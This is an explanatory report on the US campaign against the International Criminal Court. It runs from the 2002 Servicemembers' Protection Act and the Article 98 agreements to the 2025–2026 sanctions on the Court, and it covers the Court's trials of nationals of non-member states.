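The American Servicemembers' Protection Act became law in August 2002 with strong support from both parties. It barred American courts and government agencies from helping the Court, and the Court's investigators from working on American soil. It also authorised the president to use "all means necessary and appropriate", except bribes, to free Americans and certain allies held on the Court's behalf. Critics called it the Hague Invasion Act because of this power.

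Section 2007 of the law affected other countries most. From 1 July 2003, a year after the Rome Statute took effect, it banned American military aid to the government of any country that belonged to the Court. Congress exempted NATO members, Taiwan and "major non-NATO allies", a status the United States gives to close military partners such as Japan, Australia and Argentina. The president could also waive the ban for a particular country if the national interest required it or if the country had promised not to hand Americans to the Court.

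Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom had done much to create the Court, but the exemptions protected them from the ban. The threat targeted poorer members with fewer ties to Washington. Isacson (2006) monitored American military aid to Latin America for a Washington research group. In *The Impact on Latin America of the Servicemembers' Protection Act*, he recalled that he had expected even this threat to have little effect, because presidents routinely waived similar bans on aid to armies that abused human rights. But he found that Bush used the waiver sparingly.

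### Peacekeepers and the Security Council

The Act also barred American troops from joining new UN peacekeeping missions unless the president certified that they were safe from the Court or that the national interest justified the risk. Congress wanted the Security Council to exempt American peacekeepers from the Court permanently.

The administration had already started to press the UN Security Council. On 30 June 2002, the day before the Rome Statute took effect, the United States vetoed an extension of the UN mission in Bosnia. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy Regarding the International Criminal Court (ICC)*, the Council reached a compromise on 12 July by adopting Resolution 1422, which asked the Court not to proceed for one year against peacekeepers from non-party states over their conduct in missions the UN had set up or authorised.

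The resolution relied on Article 16, which lets the Council halt a case for 12 months. Critics said that the negotiators had written Article 16 for particular cases that threatened peace efforts, and that the Council was using it to protect a whole class of people before any case existed. The Council renewed the exemption in June 2003 with Resolution 1487, but France, Germany and Syria abstained.

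The United States could veto a peacekeeping mission, but it needed nine of fifteen votes to renew the exemption. In the spring of 2004, photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq became public. That June the United States could not find enough votes, and the exemption lapsed. According to Tayler, the Pentagon responded by withdrawing nine American peacekeepers from countries that had not promised to protect them.

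### The clause behind the Article 98 agreements

From 2002 Washington asked countries one by one to sign an Article 98 agreement, in which each side promised not to surrender the other's citizens to the Court without consent. These deals did not require a majority on the Council. Their name comes from Article 98(2) of the Rome Statute, which bars the Court from requesting a surrender that would make a state break an international agreement requiring a "sending State" to consent first.

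Suppose the Court wants to arrest an American who is in Ghana, a member that signed one of these agreements. If the agreement falls under Article 98(2), the Court cannot ask Ghana to surrender him unless Washington consents. The Court still has jurisdiction over him, and if he travels to South Africa, a member that refused to sign, it can ask for his arrest there. Each agreement therefore protected Americans in only one country, so Washington needed a great many of them.

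Supporters compared the agreements to status-of-forces agreements for visiting troops. The comparison works for soldiers and diplomats, but the American agreements covered every citizen. A tourist or a mercenary has no "sending State" in any ordinary sense, so Article 98(2), which uses that term, probably does not cover everyone Washington wanted to protect. Some lawyers also argued that the clause protects only agreements made before a country joined the Court. That objection is weaker, since the clause contains no date.

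The European Union took up the first objection. In September 2002 its governments agreed that a member of the Court would breach its obligations by signing the American text. They would accept a narrower agreement that covered only people sent abroad by a government and did not let a suspect escape prosecution altogether. In June 2003 they adopted a common position, which binds the foreign policy of every EU state, and committed themselves to press these principles on other countries. No EU state signed an American agreement. The EU also warned countries hoping to join it not to sign, as Senator Norm Coleman noted in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The Impact on Latin America of the American Servicemembers' Protection Act* (2007), the record of a hearing he chaired in March 2006.

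### What the signatures were worth

By July 2003, 44 governments had publicly acknowledged signing and at least seven more had signed in secret, according to the Los Angeles Times' *35 Nations Losing Military Aid Over World Tribunal Stance*. In May 2005, Angola became the hundredth government to sign. Public signings then largely stopped. Cotton, in the *African Human Rights Law Journal*, reports that the total was still 100 in May 2007 and that 54 governments had publicly refused. In sub-Saharan Africa, 37 of 47 countries had signed, while Kenya, Lesotho, Mali, Namibia, Niger, South Africa and Tanzania held out.

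The total of 100 agreements overstates the campaign's success. An agreement with a non-party state such as Angola had little immediate value, because Angola had no duty to surrender anyone to the Court. By July 2004, only 30 of the Court's members had signed one, out of just over 90.

Many of the agreements also had no legal force. Human Rights Watch's *US Bilateral Immunity Agreements* (2003) found that most signatories had not ratified them and that many might never do so. Tayler reported in October 2004 that only about a quarter were legally binding in the countries that had signed. The proportion was much higher in Latin America and the Caribbean, where 13 of 15 agreements were in force by March 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Article 98 Agreements and Sanctions on U.S. Foreign Aid to Latin America* (2007).

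Some governments signed because they could not afford to refuse. Dominica, a Caribbean island of 70,000 people, lost $400,000, almost its entire coast guard budget. As many as 15 of its citizens drowned when a boat capsized and the coast guard had no money for fuel to reach them. Dominica signed in May 2004 but still had not received the money five months later. Colombia signed to keep $130 million in aid, and an opposition senator then tried to have the agreement rescinded because the legislature had never ratified it.

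### What refusal cost

The military aid ban took effect on 1 July 2003. The Los Angeles Times reported that 35 countries lost $47 million in grants for military equipment and $613,000 in training. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, put the cut at about $30 million across 32 countries. The United States had already paid out most of that year's aid, so the larger losses came later. Dawn reported that almost $90 million was at risk in the following fiscal year.

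Congress also restricted economic aid in December 2004. An amendment named after Representative George Nethercutt stopped payments from the Economic Support Fund to governments that belonged to the Court and had not signed immunity agreements with the United States. The exemptions for NATO members and major non-NATO allies still applied. The fund paid for work on the rule of law, corruption and economic growth, and in 2004 it had given at least $42.6 million to the Latin American and Caribbean countries subject to the amendment. Private organisations in those countries could still receive money from the fund. DeShazo (2006), in *The Impact on Latin America of the American Servicemembers' Protection Act*, complained that the United States could no longer help Andean governments fight corruption or strengthen their courts. Congress later made a partial exception for democracy and rule-of-law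 programmes.

The table lists the military aid that some members had lost by July 2004. Tayler took the figures from the advocacy group Global Solutions. The reasons come from Tayler, Isacson and The American Prospect.

| Country | Aid lost by July 2004 | Reason its leaders or officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| Croatia | $5.8 million | Could not exempt Americans while sending Croats to the Yugoslav tribunal |
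| Peru | $2.7 million | Rejected foreign pressure on its policy |
| Barbados and St Vincent | About $1 million together | Barbados would not give up its principles for $300,000 in training funds |
| Brazil | $500,000 | Called American military aid "not significant" |
| Costa Rica | $400,000 | An agreement would violate its human rights principles |

These sums were small for most of the countries, but the loss could be severe for a small state that, like Dominica, relied on the money for one essential service.

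### Ecuador's refusal

Ecuador lost more than any other member. It had ratified the Rome Statute in 2002 and was an important partner in the American campaign against drug trafficking. Since 1999 it had let the United States track smugglers from an air base at Manta, on its Pacific coast.

By July 2004 Ecuador had forfeited $15.7 million in military aid, much of it for equipment to detect traffickers on the Colombian border. The Nethercutt amendment then made refusal more expensive. Ribando (2005), in *Ecuador*, estimated the losses for fiscal 2005 at $13 million in economic aid and $1.3 million in military aid. Coleman put the economic loss at only $1.2 million, but Ecuador had received about $10.5 million from the Economic Support Fund in 2004, so Ribando's figure is more plausible.

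The United States still allocated about $42 million to Ecuador that year, including $25.8 million for counter-drug work, which Congress had exempted from the sanctions. Ecuador lost about a third as much aid that year as it kept. That was a serious loss for a poor country, but Washington did not cut the programme it needed most.

Alfredo Palacio became president of Ecuador in April 2005 and wanted close military cooperation with the United States. But he refused to sign, saying in June that Washington could not defend its policy at the expense of Ecuador's sovereignty. Although Ecuador had conceded nothing, Bush waived the restrictions on its military training and economic aid in October and November 2006.

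DeShazo had warned that weaker military ties might make it harder to renew the agreement on the Manta base. Ecuador let the agreement expire in 2009, but the aid cuts were probably not the main reason, since Rafael Correa, who became president in 2007, had campaigned against the base.

### Who signed and who refused

The political scientist Judith Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why*, used the campaign to test whether treaties change what governments do. States choose which treaties to join, so a government that keeps its promises may only be doing what it wanted anyway. The American request gave every member of the Court a new reason to break its commitment. Kelley compared countries that agreed to the request with countries that refused, including both members and non-members, and examined the reasons governments gave.

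She found that American power and the threat of military sanctions persuaded some states to sign. But many that refused stressed the Court's moral value, and states with a strong rule of law at home stressed the importance of keeping their commitment. She concluded that governments act partly on principle, and that a treaty constrains its members as well as attracting states that already agree with it.

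Principle may not explain every refusal. A government that turns down a superpower has a strong incentive to say it acted on principle, and Isacson thought defiance had become an easy way for Latin American leaders to win support at home. Countries with a strong rule of law are also often richer or closer to the EU, so they had less to lose by refusing. And because some agreements were secret, any list of refusals may include governments that had signed.

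The figures for Latin America and the Caribbean fit Kelley's conclusion, though the numbers are small. Ten of the 21 Court members there exposed to the aid cuts had signed agreements by March 2007, including Bolivia, whose congress never ratified its own. Five of the ten non-party states had also signed, although they faced no cuts. If threats had been decisive, the members should have signed far more often than the non-parties. The figures cannot show whether the members felt bound by the treaty or simply valued the Court more.

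### Darfur and the generals

The United States first accepted a practical use for the Court over Darfur, in western Sudan, after accusing Sudan of genocide there. It wanted a separate African tribunal to try the crimes, but found little support. On 31 March 2005 the Security Council voted 11 to none for Resolution 1593, which referred Darfur to the Court. The United States abstained, as did Algeria, Brazil and China.

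The United States obtained an exemption in return for its abstention. If a non-party state other than Sudan sends personnel to a UN or African Union operation in Sudan, only that state's own courts can try them for crimes arising from the operation. This was close to what Scheffer had sought in Rome, but it applied only to Sudan. The abstention was also consistent with Scheffer's acceptance of Security Council referrals. Even so, it became harder to justify punishing countries for belonging to a court that the United States was content to use against Sudan.

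American commanders had a more practical complaint, that the law was keeping foreign officers from training in the United States. In 2003, 771 officers and officials from the 12 Latin American and Caribbean countries that later came under sanctions trained there, at a cost of $4.65 million. The next year only Bolivia, which had a temporary waiver, took part. General Bantz Craddock, who commanded American forces in the region, told the Senate in March 2006 that the law was preventing the United States from building long-term relationships with future leaders. The Washington Times (2006) reported his warning that officers who used to train in the United States were now going to China.

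Some analysts thought the effects were modest, and plenty of military aid continued through counter-drug programmes and joint exercises. But this continued cooperation was also an argument against the sanctions. Isacson pointed out that dozens of American personnel were still working in the sanctioned countries without an agreement to protect them, and nobody seemed worried about their legal status. The sanctions also punished armed forces, often the institutions friendliest to Washington, for decisions that civilian politicians had made.

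The administration was divided. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said that cutting aid to important military allies might be like "shooting ourselves in the foot", while the State Department's political-military bureau reportedly wanted to keep the sanctions. Neither the State Department nor the Pentagon sent a witness to Coleman's hearing. Coleman supported the Act but wanted to repair the damage. Several senators from both parties, including John McCain, shared Craddock's concern.

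In October 2006 Bush waived the training ban for 21 countries, and two weeks later he signed a law that removed it altogether. In November he waived the limits on economic aid for 14 countries. Congress repealed the rest of the military aid ban on 28 January 2008, as the U.S. Code records. But it kept the ban on cooperation with the Court and the president's authority to free detainees. Washington had given up a form of pressure that was hurting its own interests, but it still did not accept that the Court could try Americans.

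### Did the pressure slow ratification?

The aid ban gave countries a reason not to join the Court, because they could lose aid only if they ratified the treaty. If the threat worked, ratifications should have slowed after Congress passed the Act and recovered after the repeal.

Ratifications slowed, but they did not clearly recover after the ban was repealed. Thirty countries had ratified by April 2001, sixty by April 2002 and more than 90 by July 2004. The total then rose slowly to 104 by March 2007. Simmons, who has studied why governments join the Court, notes that this growth came despite American opposition. After the repeal, the pace stayed at three or four new members a year, and the Court had 121 members by 2012. The slowdown probably occurred because the most willing states had joined early. Many of them were also NATO members or other exempt allies, so the ban gave them no reason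 to wait.

Mexico joined in October 2005, knowing that it could lose military and economic aid. A government spokesman said it would support the Court "whatever the cost".

American pressure is more likely to have delayed Chile. DeShazo expected it to ratify within months of the March 2006 hearing, and that summer it was holding talks with Washington about avoiding sanctions. It joined only in 2009, after the repeal. But Chile's constitutional court had ruled in 2002 that membership required a constitutional amendment, which would have taken time anyway. The pressure may have delayed Chile and a few other countries that depended on American aid, but there is little sign that it changed the overall pace of ratification.

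## Can the Court function under US sanctions?

During the Bush years, the United States punished governments for joining the Court. Since 2020 it has sanctioned people who work for the Court, organisations that help it and, from October 2026, the Court itself. It does this by adding them to the Treasury's sanctions list, a step called designation. The United States built that list mainly for terrorists, drug traffickers and officials of hostile governments.

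### How a designation works

*Executive Order 14203* (Trump, 2025), which sets the rules for US sanctions related to the Court, freezes any property that a designated person has in the United States or in American hands. It also forbids Americans to give that person money, goods or services. Under the order, Americans include citizens wherever they live, companies set up under US law, and those companies' foreign branches, subsidiaries and employees. The Dutch subsidiary of an American software company therefore has to obey the order in the Netherlands.

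The sanctions reach foreign banks through dollar payments. When a bank in The Hague sends dollars to Uganda, the money usually passes through a bank in New York, which has to freeze it if a designated person has an interest in it. The order also forbids anyone to cause a violation, so the bank in The Hague risks a penalty too. Banks take that risk seriously. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving dollars on behalf of clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

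A foreign firm that does no business in dollars is still at risk, because the Secretary of State can sanction anyone who supplies goods, services or technology to someone already under sanctions. The government seldom has to carry out this threat, because a company that earns a little from the Court, and much more from customers who expect it to use American banks and software, has good reason to drop the Court early. Some firms stop business that the sanctions allow, which lawyers call overcompliance.

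This threat to suppliers is the main reason designating the whole Court matters more than designating its officials. While only individuals were on the list, a supplier could keep working for the Court if it avoided them, but now every supplier is at risk. Read literally, the order even covers the member states that fund the Court, since it counts a government as an "entity" that the Secretary of State can designate.

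### From two officials to the whole Court

Trump first authorised sanctions by executive order in June 2020, three months after the Court's appeals judges had allowed an investigation in Afghanistan that could include American forces. Joe Biden revoked the order in April 2021. His State Department called the sanctions "inappropriate and ineffective", but it still objected to the Court's claim to jurisdiction over Americans and Israelis.

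Biden could end the sanctions on his own because Congress had never written them into law. A bill to write sanctions into law passed the House of Representatives in January 2025, but it got only 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Nine days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14203. The current sanctions rest on that order, so a successor could revoke them in the same way.

| Date | Step |
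|---|---|
| September 2020 | The United States designates Prosecutor Fatou Bensouda and a senior member of her office, Phakiso Mochochoko |
| April 2021 | Biden revokes the 2020 order and lifts both designations |
| February 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14203 and designates Prosecutor Karim Khan |
| June to December 2025 | Eight judges and both deputy prosecutors follow |
| July and September 2025 | Washington adds Francesca Albanese, a UN expert on the Palestinian territories, and three Palestinian human rights groups |
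| August 2026 | It designates the Court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, and a senior prosecutor |
| 9 October 2026 | It designates the Court itself |

A sanctions compliance blog post, *October 9, 2026* (Mr. Sanctions, 2026), cites 17 earlier designations from a State Department fact sheet, and these match the steps under the 2025 order. The American aim also grew. *U.S. Imposes New Sanctions on Top ICC Officials* (Nicastro, 2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the August designations as part of an effort to "dismantle" the Court.

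The October designation immediately froze the Court's American assets, but Washington postponed many of the sanctions' other effects. OFAC's *Settlement Agreement between the U.S. Department of the Treasury's Office* (2026), the official notice from the Treasury office that runs the sanctions list, announced four general licences, which are standing permissions to do things the sanctions forbid. One lets Americans continue certain dealings with the Court for 180 days, until 7 April 2027, which news reports give as the start date of the sanctions. The others cover telecommunications and business software, staff pensions, and certain detainees.

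The delay is meant to pressure the members. The State Department said it was giving them time to show "meaningful progress" on American concerns, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026).

### What Washington says it wants

In the order, Trump accuses the Court of "illegitimate and baseless actions" against the United States and Israel. He repeats the legal argument from Rome that the Court has no authority over the people of countries outside the treaty. He adds that the United States and Israel are democracies whose armed forces strictly follow the laws of war, that the Court exposes American personnel to harassment and arrest, and that this threatens American sovereignty. He declared a national emergency on these grounds, which gave him the power to impose the sanctions.

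In October 2026 Rubio made a broader complaint, reported in *Rubio slaps fresh sanctions on ‘rogue’ International Criminal Court* (Christenson 2026). He said that "globalist experts" wanted the Court to prosecute American troops, Border Patrol agents and elected leaders, and that both American parties had rejected the Court's power over Americans for decades. He was right that both parties objected, as Scheffer's testimony and Clinton's advice to the Senate show. The parties have disagreed much more about sanctions, which a Democratic administration lifted in 2021 while maintaining the objection.

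The US demands have varied. In December 2025 an administration official told Reuters that Washington wanted the members to amend the treaty so that the Court could not investigate Trump or his senior officials. The official said Washington also wanted the Court to drop its cases against Israeli leaders and formally end its investigation of American troops in Afghanistan. By late November 2026, van den Berg reported, the United States wanted the Court's powers to apply only to nationals of member states. Trump had meanwhile called on every member to leave (Anderson, 2026, *The US campaign against the ICC is heating up*). Rubio told allies that Washington would dismantle the Court "piece by piece" unless they joined the American measures (Lee, 2026, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*).

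The sanctions order protects Americans and the citizens of allies outside the Court, such as Israel, Turkey and Egypt, but not Russians. The US demand that the Court limit its jurisdiction to its members' nationals goes much further, because it would also end the Court's authority over Russian soldiers in Ukraine, whose investigation the Biden administration supported.

### What happened to the people on the list

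The judges and prosecutors lost many ordinary services, including some in Europe. The French judge Nicolas Guillou told *Le Monde* in November 2025 that American companies such as Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. Expedia cancelled his booking at a hotel in France a few hours after he made it, because of the sanctions. Some European banks also refuse customers on the American sanctions list, although no European law requires this.

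Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, described similar trouble. According to the encyclopedia article *Executive Order 14203*, she and her colleagues found it extremely hard to change currencies or send money to relatives. She called each problem a small annoyance, but said that together they were "paralysing".

The sanctions also affected staff who were not on the list. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan's British bank accounts were frozen, that six senior officials had left because they feared sanctions, and that the Court's American employees had heard they might face arrest if they went home. The order also suspends entry to the United States for anyone the State Department identifies as an employee or agent of the Court.

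These measures have hurt people, but the judges have continued to decide cases. In October 2025, with six of its judges and its three most senior prosecutors under sanctions, the Court convicted a militia leader for crimes in Darfur. No public evidence shows that a judge changed a ruling to escape the sanctions, though this would be very hard to detect. Staff departures probably did more harm, since the Court can work around a judge's loss of a credit card more easily than it can replace an experienced investigator.

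### Evidence that never reaches The Hague

American organisations and specialists have long helped the Court with witnesses, documents and legal advice. Under the order, an American who provides a service to a designated prosecutor risks a fine or prison. Two American human rights advocates, Matthew Smith and Akila Radhakrishnan, stopped helping the Prosecutor's office because of this risk. Smith had been giving the office evidence about the Rohingya.

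The sanctions also led YouTube to close the channels of the three designated Palestinian groups in autumn 2025. *The Intercept* counted more than 700 videos on the channels, many of which documented alleged Israeli violations. The groups may well have kept copies, but other investigators could no longer find the videos on YouTube.

Sanctions could also disrupt the Court's access to its own evidence. In 2023 the Prosecutor's office launched a system, which runs on Microsoft's cloud service, for receiving and analysing evidence. Less than three weeks after Trump signed the order, Thorne (2025) drew attention in *Artificial Sanctions* to the possible consequences for the Court's digital evidence. If an American company stopped providing storage or software, prosecutors could lose access to evidence in every case, including cases that the US supported.

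### The Microsoft dispute

The best-known technical incident concerns Khan's email. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Microsoft had cancelled his address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the Court, but it also acknowledged that the process had ended with the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. The two accounts are compatible, because Khan lost his Microsoft account while his colleagues kept theirs. The public record does not settle who decided to cut him off.

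The incident alarmed European governments, whose offices use the same products. In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the Court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. Open-source software is harder for a foreign government to withdraw, because users can run it on their own machines and change the code. But moving an evidence archive takes much longer than replacing office software, and in September 2026 Anderson was still interviewing Thorne about how the Court might end its reliance on American technology. Thorne thought Washington might be using the Court as an "institutional pilot", a trial run for pressure on other bodies.

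European suppliers have not been a safe alternative. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026), a Russian technology report from September, says that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the Court before the United States had designated the Court. Three days later, Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) reported that Microsoft had also stopped working with the Court. The Vedomosti report calls for caution because the earlier dispute was so confused.

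In October the Treasury unexpectedly eased the problem. Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), which relays a Dutch newspaper report, says the software licence lets American companies keep supplying, developing and maintaining the Court's business software. It has no end date, unlike the 180-day licence. A State Department spokesperson told the newspaper that sanctions often include such exceptions when they serve American economic and security interests.

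So the Court will probably not lose its software on 7 April 2027. The general licence protects one of the Court's most important supplies, which seems inconsistent with Rubio's promise to cripple it. The licence also gives the Court more time to move its systems. But the Treasury can withdraw the licence at any time, and a company's lawyers may still advise it to stop serving the Court.

### Can the Court still pay its bills?

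Losing access to money is a more immediate danger to the Court than losing access to software. Members pay their contributions in euros and the Court pays most of its staff in euros, so its basic finances do not depend on the dollar. Investigations depend on it to some extent, because dollars are often the practical way to pay for drivers, interpreters and witness protection in the countries where the Court works. Quell (2026) reports in *‘Piece by piece’* that the new sanctions cut the Court off from US dollars, American financial services and technology companies.

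A euro account helps only if a European bank will run it. A large Dutch bank needs access to dollars for its other customers and could lose far more by angering the US Treasury than it earns from the Court. Insurers, airlines and payment-card companies have similar reasons to be careful. The Court has prepared by paying staff early. It advanced three months' salary in early 2025, and in September Reuters reported that staff had received their pay for the rest of the year.

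The Court has functioned under sanctions on its officials, and it can probably keep its courtrooms open after April 2027 if at least one capable European bank keeps serving it. Investigations abroad are more vulnerable, since they need many small suppliers in countries whose banks depend on New York. If no bank keeps serving the Court, members would need another way to move about €200 million a year, perhaps through a public bank or the Dutch government. That might allow the Court to pay salaries, but private hotels and airlines could still refuse its money.

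### The European law that nobody has used

The European Union adopted a law for this kind of situation, its blocking statute, in 1996, when the United States tried to punish European companies for doing business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute covers the foreign laws listed in its annex. European companies may not comply with a listed law, courts in the EU may not enforce foreign judgments based on it, and a company that suffers losses because of it can sue to recover them. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests or the EU's.

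To protect the Court, the Commission would add the American order to the annex of the EU's blocking statute. The European Parliament and the member governments would then have two months to object. In 2018, when Trump restored sanctions on Iran, the Commission acted on 6 June and the change took effect on 7 August. On that timetable, the Commission would have to act by about 7 February 2027 for the statute to cover the order when the 180-day licence expires. *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul 2026) urged the Commission in early November to act promptly.

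The Commission had not done so by then, although calls for it to act began soon after the first designations in 2025. According to Quell, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called the statute the "nuclear option" but said his government was working with the Commission so that the EU could activate it quickly. He also said the six months before the sanctions took effect left time for talks. Some governments may therefore want to keep the statute as a threat.

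The EU blocking statute's record gives them another reason to hesitate. In 2018 the statute forbade European companies to obey the renewed American sanctions on Iran, but Total, Siemens and Maersk withdrew or cut back their business there anyway. A modest fine from a European government would hurt a company much less than losing its American business.

In 2021 the EU's highest court made the statute somewhat stronger, in a case that arose after Deutsche Telekom ended its contracts with the German branch of an Iranian bank. The judges held that a company may cancel such a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests it was obeying American sanctions, it must prove that it wasn't. They also told national courts to consider whether keeping the contract would cost the company too much. A bank with a large American business could use that exception to drop the Court as a customer.

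The statute would probably work better for the Court than it did for Iran. Iran needed big companies to make big investments, whereas the Court needs a few suppliers to keep doing modest jobs, and European governments can encourage them. A firm like ProcoliX would have to think harder before leaving, and could tell Washington that European law gave it no choice. But activating the statute won't persuade a bank to serve the Court if it fears losing access to dollars. Governments would need to offer guarantees or provide a bank that has little to lose in the United States.

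### The lawsuits

American judges have limited the sanctions before, mostly to protect Americans' freedom of speech. In January 2021 a federal court in New York stopped the government from enforcing the first order against four law professors who advised the Court. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine did the same for Smith and Radhakrishnan, finding that the second order restricted more speech than its purpose required. Both rulings protected only the people who sued.

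Two newer cases seek broader relief. Three of the Court's judges have sued to overturn both their own designations and the order authorising them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. Heilprin (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets entire ICC with sweeping new sanctions* that four American organisations have brought another challenge.

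The organisations have an easier constitutional argument than the judges. In 2020 the US Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no free speech rights under the American constitution, and foreign judges in The Hague face a similar obstacle. The judges have a better chance if they can show that the president exceeded the emergency powers Congress gave him. But American courts usually defer to presidents on what counts as a foreign emergency, so the ICC cannot plan on winning before April.

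### Allies object, and the Assembly opens talks

Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom expressed "strong disagreement" with the October sanctions in a joint statement. All eight are American allies, and they include the Court's largest funders. Italy signed this time, although it had stayed out of a similar statement by 79 states in February 2025. None accepted Rubio's invitation to join the American measures, but they promised only to keep supporting the Court and named no countermeasure.

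*Regret Is Not a Defence* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026) criticises the Assembly of States Parties for its response to the designation. The title is aimed at governments that deplore the sanctions but do little to protect the Court from them.

The Assembly moved its annual session from New York to The Hague. A meeting in New York would have been difficult to run because the order let the US turn away the Court's staff. On 7 December 2026, after a week of negotiations, the members unanimously adopted a resolution on how to deal with the United States. Van den Berg (2026), in *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*, reports that the resolution creates a contact group of up to 11 members, including the Netherlands, to talk to non-party states. The group's first priority is to get the measures that threaten the Court lifted.

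The members did not adopt the American demands to limit whom the Court can investigate. The main demand was to remove the Court's authority over nationals of non-member countries, which the members could not have done by April. It would require amending Article 12, and the amendment would take effect only a year after seven eighths of the members, or 110 of 125, had ratified it. The Assembly also cannot order judges to withdraw an arrest warrant.

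Some diplomats are willing to discuss a narrower question. They told van den Berg privately that the members could clarify the Court's power to prosecute serving heads of state and government from non-party states, which was the issue in the al-Bashir case. The new tribunal for Ukraine halts such cases until the leader leaves office.

A similar rule at the Court would be easier to defend than a general exemption, because it would delay a trial instead of ruling it out. It would also protect Vladimir Putin and Benjamin Netanyahu for as long as they hold office. It would not protect American soldiers or Border Patrol agents, so it might not satisfy Washington. Members could adopt a resolution on how to interpret the treaty much faster than they could amend the treaty, but the judges would not have to follow the resolution.

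### Which members are leaving, and why

Hungary was the first member to start leaving after Trump returned to office. Viktor Orbán announced the withdrawal in April 2025, while Netanyahu was visiting Budapest despite the Court's warrant, and said the Court had become political. Hungary notified the UN in June 2025, so its membership was due to end on 2 June 2026. Péter Magyar, who defeated Orbán in the April 2026 election, said he would stop the withdrawal. The Court still counted 125 members in November 2026, the same number as before Hungary gave notice, which suggests that Hungary stayed.

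Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, all under military rule, announced in September 2025 that they were leaving the Court immediately. They called it a tool of "neo-colonialist repression" and accused it of selective justice. The treaty does not allow an immediate exit. The three states formally moved to leave only in the summer of 2026, so they should remain members until the summer of 2027.

Venezuela's parliament voted in December 2025 to repeal the law approving the treaty, shortly after the Prosecutor closed his office in Caracas. The parliament's speaker, Jorge Rodríguez, accused the Court of serving American interests, even though the United States was sanctioning it. Venezuela and Chad will probably remain members until the summer of 2027.

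American pressure doesn't explain most of these decisions well. The three Sahel governments announced theirs a year before Trump called on members to quit, and like Venezuela they described the Court as an instrument of Western power. Hungary's decision was closer to Washington's position, since Orbán was defending the same Israeli leader. Chad acted during the American campaign of 2026, but the timing alone doesn't show that Washington caused its decision. No large funder of the Court has followed these countries.

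Leaving also protects these governments less than they might expect. Under Article 127, a departing state still owes its unpaid contributions, and the Court keeps its authority over crimes committed while the state was a member. It can therefore continue its existing investigations in Mali and Venezuela. The five states together pay well under 1 percent of the budget, so their departure would cost the Court little money, but it would normally lose jurisdiction over crimes committed on their territory after they leave.

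## Has the Court brought nationals of outside powers to trial?

No American, Russian, Chinese or Israeli has stood trial at the Court. It has issued warrants for Russians and Israelis, including a serving president and a serving prime minister, but nobody has arrested them. It has never issued a public warrant for an American. The Court has tried a few people from weaker countries outside the treaty.

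### The routes to The Hague

People from non-party states can come before the Court through its territorial jurisdiction or a Security Council referral. The Court can also try members' nationals, and nationals of former members for crimes committed before their country left.

By the end of 2025 the Court had convicted nine people of war crimes or crimes against humanity, not counting one conviction it overturned on appeal. Seven came from member states: the Democratic Republic of Congo, Uganda, Mali and the Central African Republic. The other two were Bosco Ntaganda, whom Sadat counts as Rwandan, and Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a Sudanese militia leader.

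| Suspect | Route | Warrant | Arrest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callixte Mbarushimana (Rwanda) | Crimes in Congo, a member | 2010 | France, 2010 | Judges refused to confirm the charges; released 2011 |
| Bosco Ntaganda (Rwanda, disputed) | Crimes in Congo | 2006 and 2012 | Surrendered in Rwanda, 2013 | Convicted 2019; 30 years |
| Vladimir Putin (Russia) | Crimes in Ukraine, which had accepted the Court's authority | 2023 | None | At large |
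| Benjamin Netanyahu (Israel) | Crimes in Gaza; Palestine is a member | 2024 | None | At large |
| Omar al-Bashir (Sudan) | Security Council referral | 2009 and 2010 | Sudan detained him in 2019 | Never handed over |
| Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman (Sudan) | Security Council referral | 2007 | Surrendered in the Central African Republic, 2020 | Convicted 2025; 20 years |
| Osama Elmasry Njeem (Libya) | Security Council referral | 2025 | Italy, 2025, but Italy sent him home | Judges confirmed jurisdiction in November 2026 |
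| Rodrigo Duterte (Philippines) | National of a former member | 2025 | Philippines, 2025 | Judges found him fit for pre-trial proceedings in January 2026 |

Abd-Al-Rahman is the clearest example of the Court trying and convicting a national of a non-member state, and his case depended on the Security Council. Sudan protected him for years after the 2007 warrant. He surrendered in a member state in June 2020, a year after the army overthrew al-Bashir.

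Members do not always help even when the Council has referred the case. Njeem allegedly ran prisons in Tripoli where guards tortured and killed detainees. Italian police arrested him in Turin in January 2025, a day after the judges issued the warrant, and the Italian government flew him home two days later. In October 2025, the judges ruled that Italy had broken its duty to cooperate.

The ICC (2026) announced on 2 November 2026 that it had confirmed its jurisdiction over Njeem, but the judges gave different reasons. Two relied on the Council's 2011 referral of Libya, and the third on Libya's declaration accepting the Court's authority. Njeem argues that Libya is dealing with his case, and he has until 29 January 2027 to submit more material. According to Maia (2026), in *ICC*, the disagreement also concerns Sudan. If an old referral does not cover newer fighting, the Court would need another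 source of authority over the war that began in Sudan in 2023.

### Two men from Rwanda

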